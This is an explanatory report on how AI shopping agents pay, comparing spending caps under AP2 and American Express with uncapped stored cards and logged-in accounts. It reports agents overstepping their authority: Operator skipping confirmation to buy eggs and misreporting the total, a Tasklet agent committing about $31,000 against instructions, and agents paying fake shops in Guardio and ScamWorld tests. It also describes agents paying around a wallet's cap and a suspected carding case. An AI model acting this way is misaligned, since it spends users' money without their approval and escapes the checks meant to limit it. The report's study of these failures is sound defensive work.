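# AI agents that pay with stored cards, logged-in accounts and credentials they can read

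## How AI agents pay, and what a spending cap covers

An AI agent is software that takes actions for a user. Shopping agents usually run on a large language model, which reads web pages, fills in forms and clicks buttons. Some of these agents also place the order and pay. Bain & Co., a consultancy, estimated in November 2026 that agents made 0.4% of global e-commerce purchases, worth 0.2% of the total value, according to a CNBC report excerpted in Slashdot's *Will AI Bots Ever Catch on for Online Shopping?* (2026). Card networks and technology companies expect shopping by agents to grow, and several have published payment systems meant for agents.

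Those systems set a limit, called a spending cap, on the agent's authority to spend, and a party other than the agent checks each purchase against it before payment. The cap can cover the amount, the merchant, the item or the time of purchase. A way of paying that includes such a check is a capped channel. But an agent that controls a browser or a computer often has other ways to pay. It can fill in a card saved in the browser, order from a shop account the user is already signed in to, or use a password or key it finds in a file. These are uncapped channels because they have no limit specific to the agent. An agent may have access to both kinds at once, and the cap applies only to purchases it makes through a capped channel.

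### One purchase under Google's AP2

The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is Google's open specification for purchases by agents. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version current in mid-2026, divides a purchase among five roles. The shopping agent finds the goods and assembles the order. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, holds the user's means of payment. The merchant sells the goods, and the merchant's payment processor collects the money. The trusted surface is the screen on which the user reads and approves the terms, and it must run on deterministic code with no language model in it. AP2's design treats the agent itself as a possible attacker. Its *Implementation Considerations* describes the aim as constraining agents "without them having to be inherently trustworthy". For the same reason, every check in the protocol must run in deterministic code, even at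 a merchant that uses a language model for other work.

Suppose a user wants an agent to buy something for at most $200 from one named shop without the user watching. The agent first drafts two mandates. A mandate is a signed record of what the user allowed, which the other parties to the payment can verify. The Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the Payment Mandate covers what it may pay. Both drafts are "open", meaning they contain limits but no final order. The trusted surface shows them to the user and, once the user approves, produces the signed versions. These include the agent's public key, so a stranger who copied them could not use them. The designers also recommend the shortest expiry time the task permits.

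The agent then chooses an order, and the merchant sends it a signed statement of the items and the price. The agent writes "closed" mandates for that exact order and signs them with its own key. A hash (a short fingerprint computed from the merchant's statement) ties the mandates to the order, so nobody can change the order afterwards without breaking the match.

The cap takes effect at the next step. The agent sends the Payment Mandate, in its open and closed forms, to the credential provider and in some cases to the card network. The credential provider compares the closed mandate with each limit in the open one. If any comparison fails, it returns an error and does not release a payment credential. If all of them succeed, the agent receives a payment credential for this order and passes it to the merchant with the Checkout Mandate. The merchant separately compares the items, the processor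 confirms that the credential belongs to this order, and the payment goes through.

AP2's *Payment Mandate* includes a sample open mandate that allows up to $200 at one demonstration merchant and expires after an hour. The agent closes it at $199 thirteen seconds after it is created. A closed mandate for $201, or for $199 at another shop, would fail. The procedure is shorter when the user stays at the screen, because they see the final order and approve it directly.

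For payments, AP2 has limits on the amount, the payee, the card or other instrument, the intermediary that initiates a bank payment, the date, and the number and frequency of repeat purchases. The protocol enforces these limits in the sense that it specifies the comparison the verifier must make for each one. For checkout, an explainer from the vendor Eco lists limits on allowed merchants and acceptable line items. An "amount range" applies to each payment separately, so a mandate that allows repeat purchases of up to $50 would permit two orders of $45. Only the separate "budget" limit adds payments together, and it works only if the verifier keeps a running total.

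AP2 records other information without enforcing it. The risk signals that the trusted surface collects travel with the mandate, but no rule makes a payment fail because of them. The specification does not cover how the agent turns "find me decent headphones, not too expensive" into a draft with a number in it, and AP2 does not check payments against a preference that never becomes a defined limit. Developers can add new kinds of limit, but each needs an exact method of evaluation, which "decent" does not have. The signed mandates and receipts serve as evidence in a dispute about what the user approved.

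The enforcement also has weaknesses. The rule against using one open mandate for several orders binds the shopping agent, which the designers do not want to trust. To make the rule hold, they suggest guarding the agent's signing key with fixed code. One company may also play several or all of the five roles, in which case the check is only as independent as that company makes it. The published text is also inconsistent about units. It defines the ceiling as a whole number of cents, but one example gives it as 100.50, which looks like dollars. A verifier that used the wrong unit would be off by a factor of 100.

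It is unclear how much of this is used in practice. In July 2026, Lumar, which sells website audits, listed AP2 as being in early pilots, with no verified production use by third parties. The protocol had been donated three months earlier to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards.

### American Express's Intent Intelligence

American Express has built a comparable system from the card issuer's side. In April 2026 it announced a developer kit for agents with five services, including agent registration, payment credentials for agents, and Intent Intelligence, which captures what the customer wants to buy. In October it published the Intent Intelligence framework for others to adopt.

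The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* describes four stages. First, an interface captures the customer's instructions, such as the merchant and the maximum budget, and the customer proves their identity and approves them. The system then creates an identifier for that intent and a "Proof of Intent Token" that represents the intent's main limits. With the token, the agent can obtain a digital payment credential, limited to the approved intent, to use at checkout in place of the real card number. Finally, the identifier and token serve as controls on the rest of the purchase and as evidence afterwards.

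The credential in the third stage is an agentic token, a substitute card number that a card company issues for an agent's use, with limits and information about the purchase attached. In *The next generation of commerce*, American Express commits to issuing these tokens only to verified agents. Visa's rival programme is called Intelligent Commerce, and Mastercard's is called Agent Pay. A single-use virtual card is a simpler option. Its number is issued for one purchase, usually for the exact amount, and works at an ordinary checkout without the shop's cooperation.

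It is harder to tell which of the customer's limits American Express enforces, and which it only records, than it is for AP2. Every card payment request includes the merchant and amount, so an issuer that knows the approved values can refuse a request that doesn't match them. etailment's *American Express* (2026) reports that customers can also set expiry dates, tell the agent to buy only when a product is back in stock, or allow travel insurance only after the flight booking has succeeded. Customers may be able to set these conditions without the issuer declining payments that break them.

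Checking the item itself is difficult. Hannah Bozian, an American Express vice-president, gives the example of a customer who asks for white Nike shoes in size 9. In Infobae's *Crean un sistema para frenar compras no autorizadas por humanos* (2026), the agent sends the order to Adidas by mistake and the system blocks it. In Inc. Russia's version, the agent chooses Adidas shoes. The payment request would show that an order went to the wrong merchant, but not that the agent bought the wrong shoes from the right merchant at an acceptable price. To catch the wrong shoes, the issuer needs to know what is in the basket. American Express handles basket data through a separate service, Cart Context, which can supply the details before or after a transaction. Its specification was still under development in April 2026.

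Whatever the technology, a payment system can record some instructions but can't check whether the agent followed them. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, told This Week in Fintech that the company stores the intent an agent shares and uses it to help approve the transaction. But a claim under the company's planned cover for agent errors may fail if the customer asked for the "best" product or a "really nice" one. Tearsheet's *How American Express is underwriting AI agent error to unlock trust* gives the example of a "quiet hotel room under $250". A payment system can check the room's price but not whether it is quiet.

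American Express told the trade publication Digital Commerce 360 that it had no live integrations of Intent Intelligence yet, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked for* (2026). For now, both examples describe how a capped channel should behave, and neither provides a track record.

### A spending cap is different from a stated limit

A user can also give an agent a stated limit, such as by typing "Don't spend more than $50" in a chat window. The agent may well obey, but nothing outside it enforces the limit. No other party will notice if the agent pays too much because it misread a price, left out the delivery fee, or followed a prompt injection (text that someone has placed in a web page or document so that the agent treats it as an instruction).

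The same sentence can be a stated limit or a spending cap, depending on what software does with it. *Intelligent Commerce*, a guide from Visa's payment subsidiary Cybersource for businesses that connect agents to Visa's system, gives sample customer messages, including "My purchase limit is $150." On its own, that message is a stated limit. In its technical reference, Cybersource also requires a "decline threshold" amount in each mandate. Once the business's software has copied $150 into that field, the customer has a spending cap. If the software copies $1,500 instead, or if the agent pays by some other route, $150 remains only a stated limit. In practice, a limit is only a stated one if nobody would refuse the payment when the agent ignored it.

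Even a working spending cap leaves many mistakes uncovered. Visa tested 22 models from 12 AI laboratories on shopping tasks, such as buying a television or a laptop, and reported in November 2026 that about 43% of the runs failed, according to a CNBC report relayed by Slashdot. In more than half of the failed runs, and so more than a fifth of all runs, the agent bought a product that did not meet the customer's requirements. A cap would limit the loss from each of these purchases, but it would stop only those where the wrong product also cost more than the cap allowed.

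### Three channels without a cap

A mandate works because the agent presents it and another party refuses to proceed without it. Under AP2, the merchant must receive a Checkout Mandate before completing the order, and the credential provider must receive a Payment Mandate before releasing a credential. An ordinary web checkout has no such step, so a missing mandate causes no error. The project's introduction to AP2 attributes this to existing payment systems assuming that a human is clicking "buy" on a trusted website. The three uncapped channels all rely on that assumption, but they differ in what the shop and the bank can see.

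The simplest way for an agent to pay is with a stored card. A browser, digital wallet or shop account holds the card details, so the agent doesn't have to type them again. If the browser fills in the form, the shop receives the card number, expiry date and billing address, along with technical traces of the browser and its internet connection. A shop with good bot detection may suspect automation from those traces, but they don't show what the user allowed. The bank that issued the card sees even less context. It receives the merchant's name, the amount, the card details and perhaps the result of a security-code or address check, so the request looks like any other online purchase by the cardholder. If the user has set a $50 limit in another application, the request doesn't include it.

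With a logged-in account, the agent operates a shop or bank account because the user has signed in or shared the login. The shop sees its own customer, with a known delivery address, an order history and often a saved card, so an agent using a shop account is often also paying with a stored card. When the order goes through, the shop charges that card, and the bank sees a familiar merchant charging a familiar card. If the account is at a bank, the bank sees a payment instruction from its customer's session. In all these cases, the shop or bank treats possession of the login as permission. American Express' *Program Terms of Service*, which cover the use of its cards at partner sites, warn that anyone with the customer's login for such a site may be able to use the service, which applies to an agent as much as to a family member or a thief.

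Shops and banks can stop agents from paying this way, but they do so by excluding the agents rather than checking their spending limits. Coach and Gap let agents browse but not check out, according to the same CNBC report. American Express told customers in November 2026 that agents signing in with their credentials "may no longer be able to connect".

A readable credential is a password, key or card number that appears in the text, files, pages or vaults an agent can read. Readable credentials cover more cases than stored cards and logged-in accounts, because the user need not have saved a card for the agent or signed in to anything. For example, the agent could use a card number in an old email or a shop password in a notes file. The recipient sees a correct card number, a successful login or a valid key, and cannot tell whether the user meant the agent to have it. If the agent uses a key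 to a paid online service, the provider may meter the usage and bill the account later, in which case the bank sees no payment until the invoice is due. A payment made with the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet may not involve a bank.

### What still bounds a loss

Even without a spending cap, an agent can spend only as much as the card or account allows. A credit card has a credit line, and a debit card draws on an account balance, possibly with a daily limit and an overdraft. These limits are usually far above what a user would have allowed for one errand, and an agent with access to several cards can spend up to the limit on each.

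Below that bound, the issuer's fraud checks may stop a payment that looks unusual for the customer. They may well catch a large order from an unknown shop abroad, but they will almost certainly miss a grocery order that is $30 too large, from the usual shop to the usual address, because it resembles the customer's normal shopping. Issuers can also ask for extra authentication, such as a code on the customer's phone or an approval in the banking app. European rules require this for many online payments, with exemptions, while American issuers mostly use it for payments that look risky. This authentication puts a person back into the transaction, provided that the agent cannot read the code in the user's messages or email and the user looks at the amount before approving.

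Shops set their own limits, for example on quantities or on high-value orders from new accounts. CNBC found that agents also often fail to get past logins at checkout, and that some need a human to get past a Captcha, the puzzle websites use to screen out bots. These obstacles have probably prevented some bad purchases, but nobody designed them to control spending, and agents may get better at passing them.

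Many agents ask the user to confirm before paying. How reliable this safeguard is depends on what triggers the request. If fixed code in the browser stops at the payment page and waits for a click, the request is a real barrier that the agent cannot bypass. If the language model decides which purchases are important enough to ask about, the request is closer to a stated limit and can fail for the same reasons.

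Refunds and card disputes are the last protection, and they work only after the agent has paid. If the user can cancel the order or return the parcel, they may get all the money back and lose only time. They may get nothing back for a perishable delivery, a non-refundable ticket or a cryptocurrency transfer. Whether the bank has to cover the loss depends on liability rules that predate shopping agents.

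### A $50 cap and a grocery account

Suppose a user has set a $50 cap in an agent wallet that follows AP2. The same agent controls a browser where the user is logged in to a grocery shop with a saved credit card. The user asks for the week's groceries, and the agent fills a basket that comes to $83.

If the agent pays through the wallet, the credential provider finds that $83 exceeds the $50 cap and returns an error instead of a means of payment. If the agent instead clicks "place order" in the grocery account, the shop charges the saved card, and the request goes to the card's issuer without passing through the wallet.

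| Check | Agent wallet | Logged-in grocery account |
|---|---|---|
| $83 against the $50 cap | Credential provider refuses | Nobody makes the comparison |
| Proof that the user allowed an agent to buy | Signed mandate | None; the open session is enough |
| Credit line | Payment never gets this far | Issuer checks; $83 fits easily |
| Issuer's fraud check | Payment never gets this far | Usual shop, card and address; very likely passes |
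| Extra authentication | Payment never gets this far | Possible, unlikely for a familiar purchase |
| Confirmation prompt | Depends on the agent | Depends on the agent |
| Refund | Nothing to refund | Shop's rules on cancellations and returns |

The $83 order through the grocery account is a bypass, meaning a payment through an uncapped channel when a spending cap in force for the same agent would have stopped it. A $45 order through the same account would not have been a bypass, because the cap would have permitted it, assuming it allowed purchases from that shop. If the user had never set up the wallet, there would have been no cap to bypass, and the overspend would have been an ordinary loss through an uncapped channel. An instruction in the chat to keep to $50 would not change the second column, because none of the parties in it can see the chat.

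An agent could spend outside a wallet's cap without any malice. If the wallet returns an error while the agent is buying groceries, the agent still has an open session on the grocery site, where it can order the same basket with one click. It might respond to the error by ordering there instead. It is just as conceivable that it would never try the wallet, because the site offers the saved card by default. A single-use virtual card leaves the same choice, since the payment page that accepts its number may also display the saved card. Users of Meta's Muse can already have both a capped wallet (Stripe's Link) and a logged-in browser.

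The two routes also leave different records. If the wallet declines a payment and the agent then pays by card instead, the wallet's log contains one declined payment of $83 and no spending against the cap, while the card statement contains a normal grocery order. The wallet company would conclude that its control had worked, and the card issuer would see nothing unusual. Only someone with both records, or the user on opening the delivery, could tell that something had gone wrong.

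## Unapproved purchases: the Operator grocery order and other reports

The best-documented unapproved purchase by an agent is a $31.43 grocery order that Operator placed in February 2025, while the technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing it. Operator worked in its own web browser by reading the screen, clicking and typing. OpenAI had released it on 23 January as a preview for US subscribers to its most expensive personal plan (*Introducing Operator*, 2025).

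### The egg order

In *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (The Washington Post, 2025), Fowler described asking Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and giving it his address. To search, Operator needed his logins for grocery delivery services. Whenever a site required a password, Operator paused and let the user type it into its browser, and it kept no record of what the user typed. This protected the password, but the session stayed open when Operator took control again, and Fowler's grocery accounts held saved credit cards. He wrote that he had not thought about the cards at the time. Signing in let Operator use both the accounts and the stored cards, with no spending cap on either, without seeing a card number.

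Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on the site Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator switched to Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the Mercato price. The rest of the bill was $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees, a $3 priority fee, a $3 tip and 25 cents for a bag. Operator turned down an offer of Instacart membership. It reported the purchase in its own window but gave the total as $19.68, probably because the checkout screen obscured some of the fees.

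The eggs arrived, and Fowler mentions no refund, so he presumably paid for them. The loss was small because eggs are cheap. If Operator had placed a larger order, only the card's credit limit, the issuer's fraud checks and Instacart's own rules could have stopped it.

Fowler's column is the only first-hand account of this case. AI Incident Database's *OpenAI's Operator Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized $31.43 Transaction Despite Safety Protocol* dates the case to 7 February and relies solely on that column, which the NZ Herald reprinted. But Fowler is a named user who itemised the charge and photographed the carton, and OpenAI accepted that its agent had made a mistake.

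### The confirmation that Operator skipped

Operator should have asked Fowler before it placed the order. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which describes the agent's tests and safeguards, the company trained the model to seek approval before actions such as completing a purchase or sending an email. OpenAI also put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* (2025) reproduces an extract that the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained. It told the model to ask for "final confirmation before the final step" of tasks with outside effects, including purchases. The model did not need confirmation to add items to a cart, so Operator was free to fill one to find out what the eggs would cost.

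OpenAI knew that the model would sometimes fail to ask for confirmation. On a test set of 607 tasks, the finished model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. That average also covers emails, deletions and other risky actions, so the failure rate for purchases alone may have been higher or lower. Before adding safeguards, OpenAI had run the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users and found 13 errors. Five were possibly severe or hard to reverse, including a wrong item in a food delivery order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%.

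Operator had another safeguard, called watch mode, which paused the agent when the user became inactive or left the page. OpenAI applied it to some sensitive sites, such as email services. It evidently wasn't active on Instacart, because Operator carried on after Fowler had walked away. If it had been, it would probably have delayed the order until he came back.

OpenAI told The Washington Post that it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests that the company knew of other cases. It promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user. The statement gave no cause for the egg order. Fowler's remark about checking the final price may have led the model to treat checkout as part of the task, though he had made it about a different shop.

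AARP's *Are You Ready to Let an AI Agent Shop for You?* describes a reporter's better experience with Operator in mid-2025. Operator prepared to book flights and to buy a laptop and groceries, and each time it stopped before paying. But he had not given it the logins and payment details it needed to finish, so his tests don't show what it would have done if it had access to a saved card.

### How OpenAI's later agents handle purchases

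OpenAI moved Operator to a newer model in May 2025 and repeated the confirmation test. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of cases overall and in all of the financial transactions, according to OpenAI (2025). This is an improvement, but OpenAI did not publish how many financial transactions the test included. If the original 607 tasks were spread evenly over their 20 categories, about 30 were financial transactions. A model that skipped one confirmation in 20 would still get a perfect score on 30 tasks about a fifth of the time.

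Two months later OpenAI folded Operator into ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists failing to get the user's confirmation as a separate risk. It reports that the agent got confirmation in 100% of financial transactions and 91% of cases overall. OpenAI considers the 91% figure an underestimate because of faults in the test. The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* records that the agent needed the user's input to check out a cart, although in some cases it could proceed if the user did not answer a request for feedback.

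OpenAI has since withdrawn both products, and its help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work. At launch in July 2026, ChatGPT Work's cloud browser could not sign in to websites, fill in saved details or complete payments. If a site required any of these, the task stopped, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. These restrictions would have prevented the egg order, but they also prevented purchases that users wanted.

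In November 2026 OpenAI reintroduced purchases through ChatGPT Wallet, which serves the company's personal agents, known as dots, and is available at first to some US subscribers. CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* (2026) reports that the user sees the merchant, the items, the total and the card, and must then pass a security check such as Face ID. The card network creates a substitute card number for the purchase only after that check. The agent never receives the real number, so it can't pay through the wallet without the user's approval. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet That Allows AI Agents To Pay For You* (2026) reports that each approval leaves a record of what the user allowed.

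The wallet does not yet let users set a spending cap. NDTV's *ChatGPT Can Now Shop And Pay For You* (2026) reports that OpenAI eventually wants users to be able to approve purchases in advance, within limits on amount, product category and period, but says that this needs further safeguards. The security check also protects only payments made through the wallet. If a dot were signed in to a shop with a saved card, the user would again depend on the agent to ask for approval.

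### The Davos commitment

An agent can also cost its user money without making a payment itself. In January 2026 Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a small start-up in San Francisco, asked an agent on Tasklet, an automation platform built by the start-up Shortwave, to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He then went to bed. The agent looked for people connected with the event and texted them. After a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, it agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). According to a New York Times article republished as The Star's *AI agents* (2026), this went against Heyneman's instructions.

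Heyneman told the organisers that he didn't have the money, and they threatened to keep him out. He eventually paid a little under €4,000 (about $4,600) himself for attendance alone, far less than the agent had promised. It is unclear how much of that was a loss, since he might have had to pay something to attend anyway.

Nothing in the published accounts suggests that the agent used a card, a bank login or any other payment credential. It only needed to send messages. It is uncertain whether those messages legally bound Heyneman, but the organisers treated the bill as his. A spending cap would not have helped him, because a payment system checks the cap when someone tries to pay, and by then the agent had already made the promise. Even if a cap had blocked the payment of 24,000 francs, the organisers would still have expected the money.

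A control on outgoing messages fits this case. Andrew Lee, who runs Shortwave, suggested letting an agent draft any number of emails but send none without the user's approval. He told CBS News, in *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, that such problems can arise when a user gives an agent conflicting instructions. He also said his company did not yet recommend using agents for shopping.

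### The $8,000 and $3,000 stories

Two larger losses from 2026 often come up alongside the egg order. Sujith describes one in *OpenClaw agent bought an $8000 tutorial by mistake*, a post on DEV Community, a blogging site for programmers. OpenClaw is open-source agent software that people run on their own machines. In Sujith's account, the agent had access to a browser session with stored payment details and spent more than $8,000 on online courses without asking. The user found out when the bank sent an alert.

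Sujith calls the report "confirmed" but cites only "Reddit Developer Forum", without a link. He quotes an unnamed developer whose agent enrolled in ten courses at $600 to $1,200 each. The total could therefore be anywhere from $6,000 to $12,000, which fits the headline figure but does little to support it. The post does not identify the user, the course seller or the bank, and includes no receipt.

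The post also describes the user's request inconsistently, in one place as "find learning resources" and in another as finding courses and enrolling in the top-rated ones. If the user asked the agent only to find courses, it had no permission to buy any. If the user asked it to enrol in paid courses, it may have done as it was told, and the complaint would be about the price.

In the other story, an agent spends $3,000 on furniture and subscriptions. We can't use it as a case because we have no named user, receipt or first-hand post to support it.

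Either story could be true. The egg order shows that an agent can buy things with a saved card when nobody asked it to, and there is no technical reason such purchases would stop at $31. But that also makes such stories easy to invent or exaggerate. Without an identifiable user, nobody can check whether the agent or a person placed the order, whether a spending cap was in force, or whether the seller refunded the money. Further articles add no evidence if they all trace back to the same anonymous comment. Neither story can count as evidence of how often agents overspend or how much they lose. Order confirmations, a card statement and the agent's log would be enough to change that for either one.

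### When the agent decides whether to ask

A confirmation prompt is supposed to catch the agent's mistakes, but in Operator, the model that could misunderstand the task also decided whether to show the prompt. A misunderstood task and a missing prompt are therefore likely to occur together. If the model misinterprets the request as an instruction to buy the eggs, it is less likely to show the prompt, and if it doesn't recognise a button as the final step, it won't apply the rule. The 92% average could overstate the protection in ambiguous cases, where users need it most.

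The agent can also put wrong information in the approval prompt. If Operator had asked Fowler to approve the order, it might well have quoted $19.68, the figure it reported afterwards. He would probably have refused, since he had not asked it to buy anything, but a user who did want eggs could have agreed to $19.68 and paid $31.43. In another of Fowler's tests, Operator missed a minus sign and offered him an internet plan for $13 a month, when the plan was $13 cheaper than his current one. Google's AP2 addresses this by having the merchant sign a statement of the price.

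Fowler learned about the purchase from his card app's alert, which did not depend on Operator. But the alert came after the payment, when he could only try to cancel the order or get a refund.

Fowler had set no spending cap, so Operator did not bypass one when it ordered the eggs. A $50 cap would have allowed the order anyway, unless it also restricted the shop or the item. Fowler needed a check that would refuse any purchase he had not approved, whatever the price, without relying on Operator to trigger it.

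## Saved cards on fake shops and in card-testing fraud

Operator ordered the eggs from a genuine shop, which delivered them. At a fake shop, the user may lose more than the price of the order, because whoever runs the shop also receives the card details and can try to use them elsewhere.

### Guardio's fake Walmart shop

Guardio, which sells protection against online scams, tested this in August 2025 on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in AI agent. The researchers, who describe the test in *Scamlexity*, built a fake Walmart shop with product listings and a checkout. They opened it in Comet, where they had saved an address and a credit card, and told the agent, "Buy me an Apple Watch."

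In the run Guardio describes, the agent found the watch, put it in the cart, filled in the saved address and card details, and completed the order without asking for confirmation. It ignored several signs that the site did not belong to Walmart. Google Safe Browsing, a service that warns browsers about dangerous sites, was active in Comet but did not block the page, which is unsurprising because Guardio had only just created the site.

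Guardio ran the test "multiple times" but did not publish the number of runs or how often each outcome occurred. In some runs Comet refused because it found the shop suspicious, and in others it stopped and asked the user to complete the checkout. The test therefore shows that Comet could give a stored card to a fake shop, but not how likely it was to do so. Nobody lost money, because Guardio controlled the shop and only its researchers received the card details.

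The trade publication iTnews got a more reassuring result in the same month. Its staff asked Comet to buy goods online, and the agent filled a cart but would not enter payment details or personal information (iTnews, *AI browsers fall for scams and phishing, security researchers say*). Guardio also saw this outcome, so the two accounts don't contradict each other. Guardio has a commercial reason to lead with the worst run, but it also reported the runs in which Comet behaved well. Amazon (2025) cited press coverage of Guardio's findings in a cease-and-desist letter to Perplexity.

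Guardio started the agent on the fake shop's page, assuming that the user had already reached it through an advertisement, an email or a search result. Malwarebytes' *We found 120 fake Walmart stores trying to steal your credit card* (2026) describes real-world fake shops aimed at human shoppers. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ScamWorld*, document a fake shop using the name of the supermarket chain ALDI, which they reached through the top sponsored result of a Google search.

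AI tools can also lead shoppers to fake shops. Podqi, a firm that looks for trademark and copyright infringement, asked several of them where to buy particular brands. More than 18% of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid site, according to CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*. Perplexity, for example, recommended a fake shop as the official site of the clothing brand Stussy. Android Authority's *ChatGPT was caught recommending fake scam stores* relays reports of shoppers who lost money ordering from cloned shops that had appeared in ChatGPT's results. Those shoppers placed the orders themselves, but an agent that relied on the same results could end up at the same shops.

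### What Perplexity changed

Perplexity updated Comet's assistant in November 2025. The new version asks for approval before it clicks links or fills in forms, according to AlternativeTo's *Perplexity Comet Assistant adds advanced multitasking and user permission controls* (2025). It also pauses before riskier steps such as logging in or making a purchase, according to The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. It is unclear whether Guardio's test prompted the change.

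A pause before payment would have interrupted the order that Guardio describes, but independent evidence that Comet pauses reliably is lacking. The AI Agent Index is an academic survey of agents released by 2025. In its entry *Comet*, the reviewers note that the agent did not seem to pause for the user and that they had not seen it ask for approval. They also found no third-party testing. The reviewers may have used Comet before the update, so their entry doesn't show that the new prompts fail. Browser agents had the highest rate of missing safety information in the index, at 64%, according to University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

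Even a confirmation prompt that always appears gives limited protection at a fake shop. A user who wants an Apple Watch and believes the shop is Walmart will probably approve the purchase. The prompt helps if it makes the user look at the web address, and it helps more if it displays the address prominently or if the browser first compares the address with the real shop's.

### Tests of newer models in November 2026

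Two tests from November 2026 give actual rates. Neither used Comet, so they don't show whether Perplexity's update worked, but they cover models that developers were using for agents at the time.

Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own servers and gave agents based on six models ordinary tasks, such as booking a rental or buying a course. Each site showed at least one sign of the fraud before the final step, such as confirming a payment, and an agent counted as deceived if it took that step. The share of tasks on which agents were deceived ranged from 11% with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Every model completed at least 94% of the tasks on 53 legitimate sites, so the low rates did not come from a general failure to finish tasks.

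Agents went ahead with 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. The rate was 31% for shops and sellers that would never deliver. A fake shop can also collect card details through what appears to be an ordinary payment, so the 2% rate understates the risk of exposing them. The sites that deceived the most models looked like ordinary shops or services and asked for an ordinary payment.

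The agents could often recognise the fraud, and identified 97% of the scam sites when the researchers asked them directly whether a site was a scam. In 45% of the runs in which they were deceived, they mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. Most of the deceived agents that expressed a concern gave the user's request as their reason for continuing. Some treated the user's spending limit as approval of unexpected fees, although tasks with a budget showed no clear difference overall. An agent can therefore stay within a stated limit but take it as permission to pay for something the user did not ask for.

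With three of the models, Wu and colleagues also added a sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites may be scams and telling the agent to check before paying or sharing details. On payment tasks, the share of runs in which the agent was deceived fell from 34% to 2%, while completion of legitimate tasks fell by 3 percentage points. Telling the agents that the payments were real and irreversible had almost no effect. The scam warning seems worth adding, but it still relies on the model to follow it.

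These rates don't directly predict losses to customers. All the payments were simulated, the agents started on the scam site, and the researchers had no human shoppers for comparison. For about half of the sites, the researchers added the sign of fraud themselves, because on the original site the fraud might show only after payment. Agents might do worse on sites with no such sign. On the other hand, most of the models were small, fast versions, and a commercial browser may have protections that the test setup lacked.

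The other test covered only the choice of product. On 14 and 15 November, Slobodan Manić of the publication No Hacks had nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google choose Christmas presents from invented listings. One listing in each set was a fake deal, with a perfect rating from tens of thousands of reviews and a price between a fifth and a quarter of its competitors' prices, according to Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*. The models bought the fake deal in 1,202 of the 3,240 shopping trips that included one. In 315 cases a model wrote that a deal looked suspicious, and in 137 of those it bought the fake anyway. The models could ask the user a question before buying, but none asked about the suspicious deal.

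Claude Opus 5.5 never bought the fake in 360 attempts, while Claude Haiku 5.5 bought it 60% of the time, according to *ИИ-агенты покупают поддельные скидки в 37% случаев* (2026), a report on the test by the Russian technology site iXBT. The models bought the fake 19% of the time when Manić expressed no preference and 53% of the time when he asked for the best value. Many real requests resemble the second kind, such as Fowler's request for the cheapest eggs. This test also involved no real shops or payments, and Manić ran the models directly, without any checks that the companies' consumer apps may add.

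Haiku 5.5 was in both tests and was deceived on only 18% of tasks in ScamWorld. The difference may be due to what the model could see. It could read the whole site in ScamWorld, but in Manić's test it saw only product listings, and the main clue was a deal that was too good to be true. Agents don't fall for fake shops at a single rate, and a user can't infer one from the model's name.

### The Comet agent and the eleven cards

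An agent can also use cards on behalf of someone who has no right to them. In card testing, also called carding, criminals try stolen card numbers at a shop to find out which still work. HUMAN Security, which sells bot detection to websites, published a possible case in December 2025. *Emerging Signs of AI-Agent Abuse* (Kaiserman, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) describes two days of activity by a Comet agent on one customer account at an unnamed retailer.

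HUMAN's records cover two purchase attempts, each with its own cart. The agent tried to add eleven credit cards to the account and tried to pay six times. The first five payment attempts were for the first purchase, and all failed. One used the account's default stored card, and another used its loyalty points. On the sixth attempt, during the second purchase, the agent paid with loyalty points and the order went through. Some attempts were only seconds apart. HUMAN says its software blocked every card payment.

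HUMAN infers from this sequence that somebody was probably testing cards. It calls the activity "potential" carding and says the timing suggests a mix of human instructions and automated steps. The company does not identify the person behind the agent or say whether the cards were stolen, whose names were on them or whether the account's owner complained. It presents the case as an example of what attackers can do in compromised accounts, but gives no evidence that this account was compromised.

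HUMAN even had to infer that the agent was Comet. According to the AI Agent Index, Perplexity's documentation does not describe how Comet identifies itself to websites, and outside accounts report that it looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. HUMAN may well have a reliable way to tell Comet from Chrome, but its article does not describe one.

Part of the sequence could be innocent. A customer whose default card fails might add another card, or tell the agent to sort out the payment, and then fall back on points. The card payments failed because HUMAN blocked them, so the failures don't show that the banks would have refused the cards. Only three of the payment attempts could have used the eleven new cards, so the agent probably didn't test most of them by trying to buy something. It could have tested them just by adding them, because some shops check a card with its issuer when it is added,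 but HUMAN does not say whether this retailer did.

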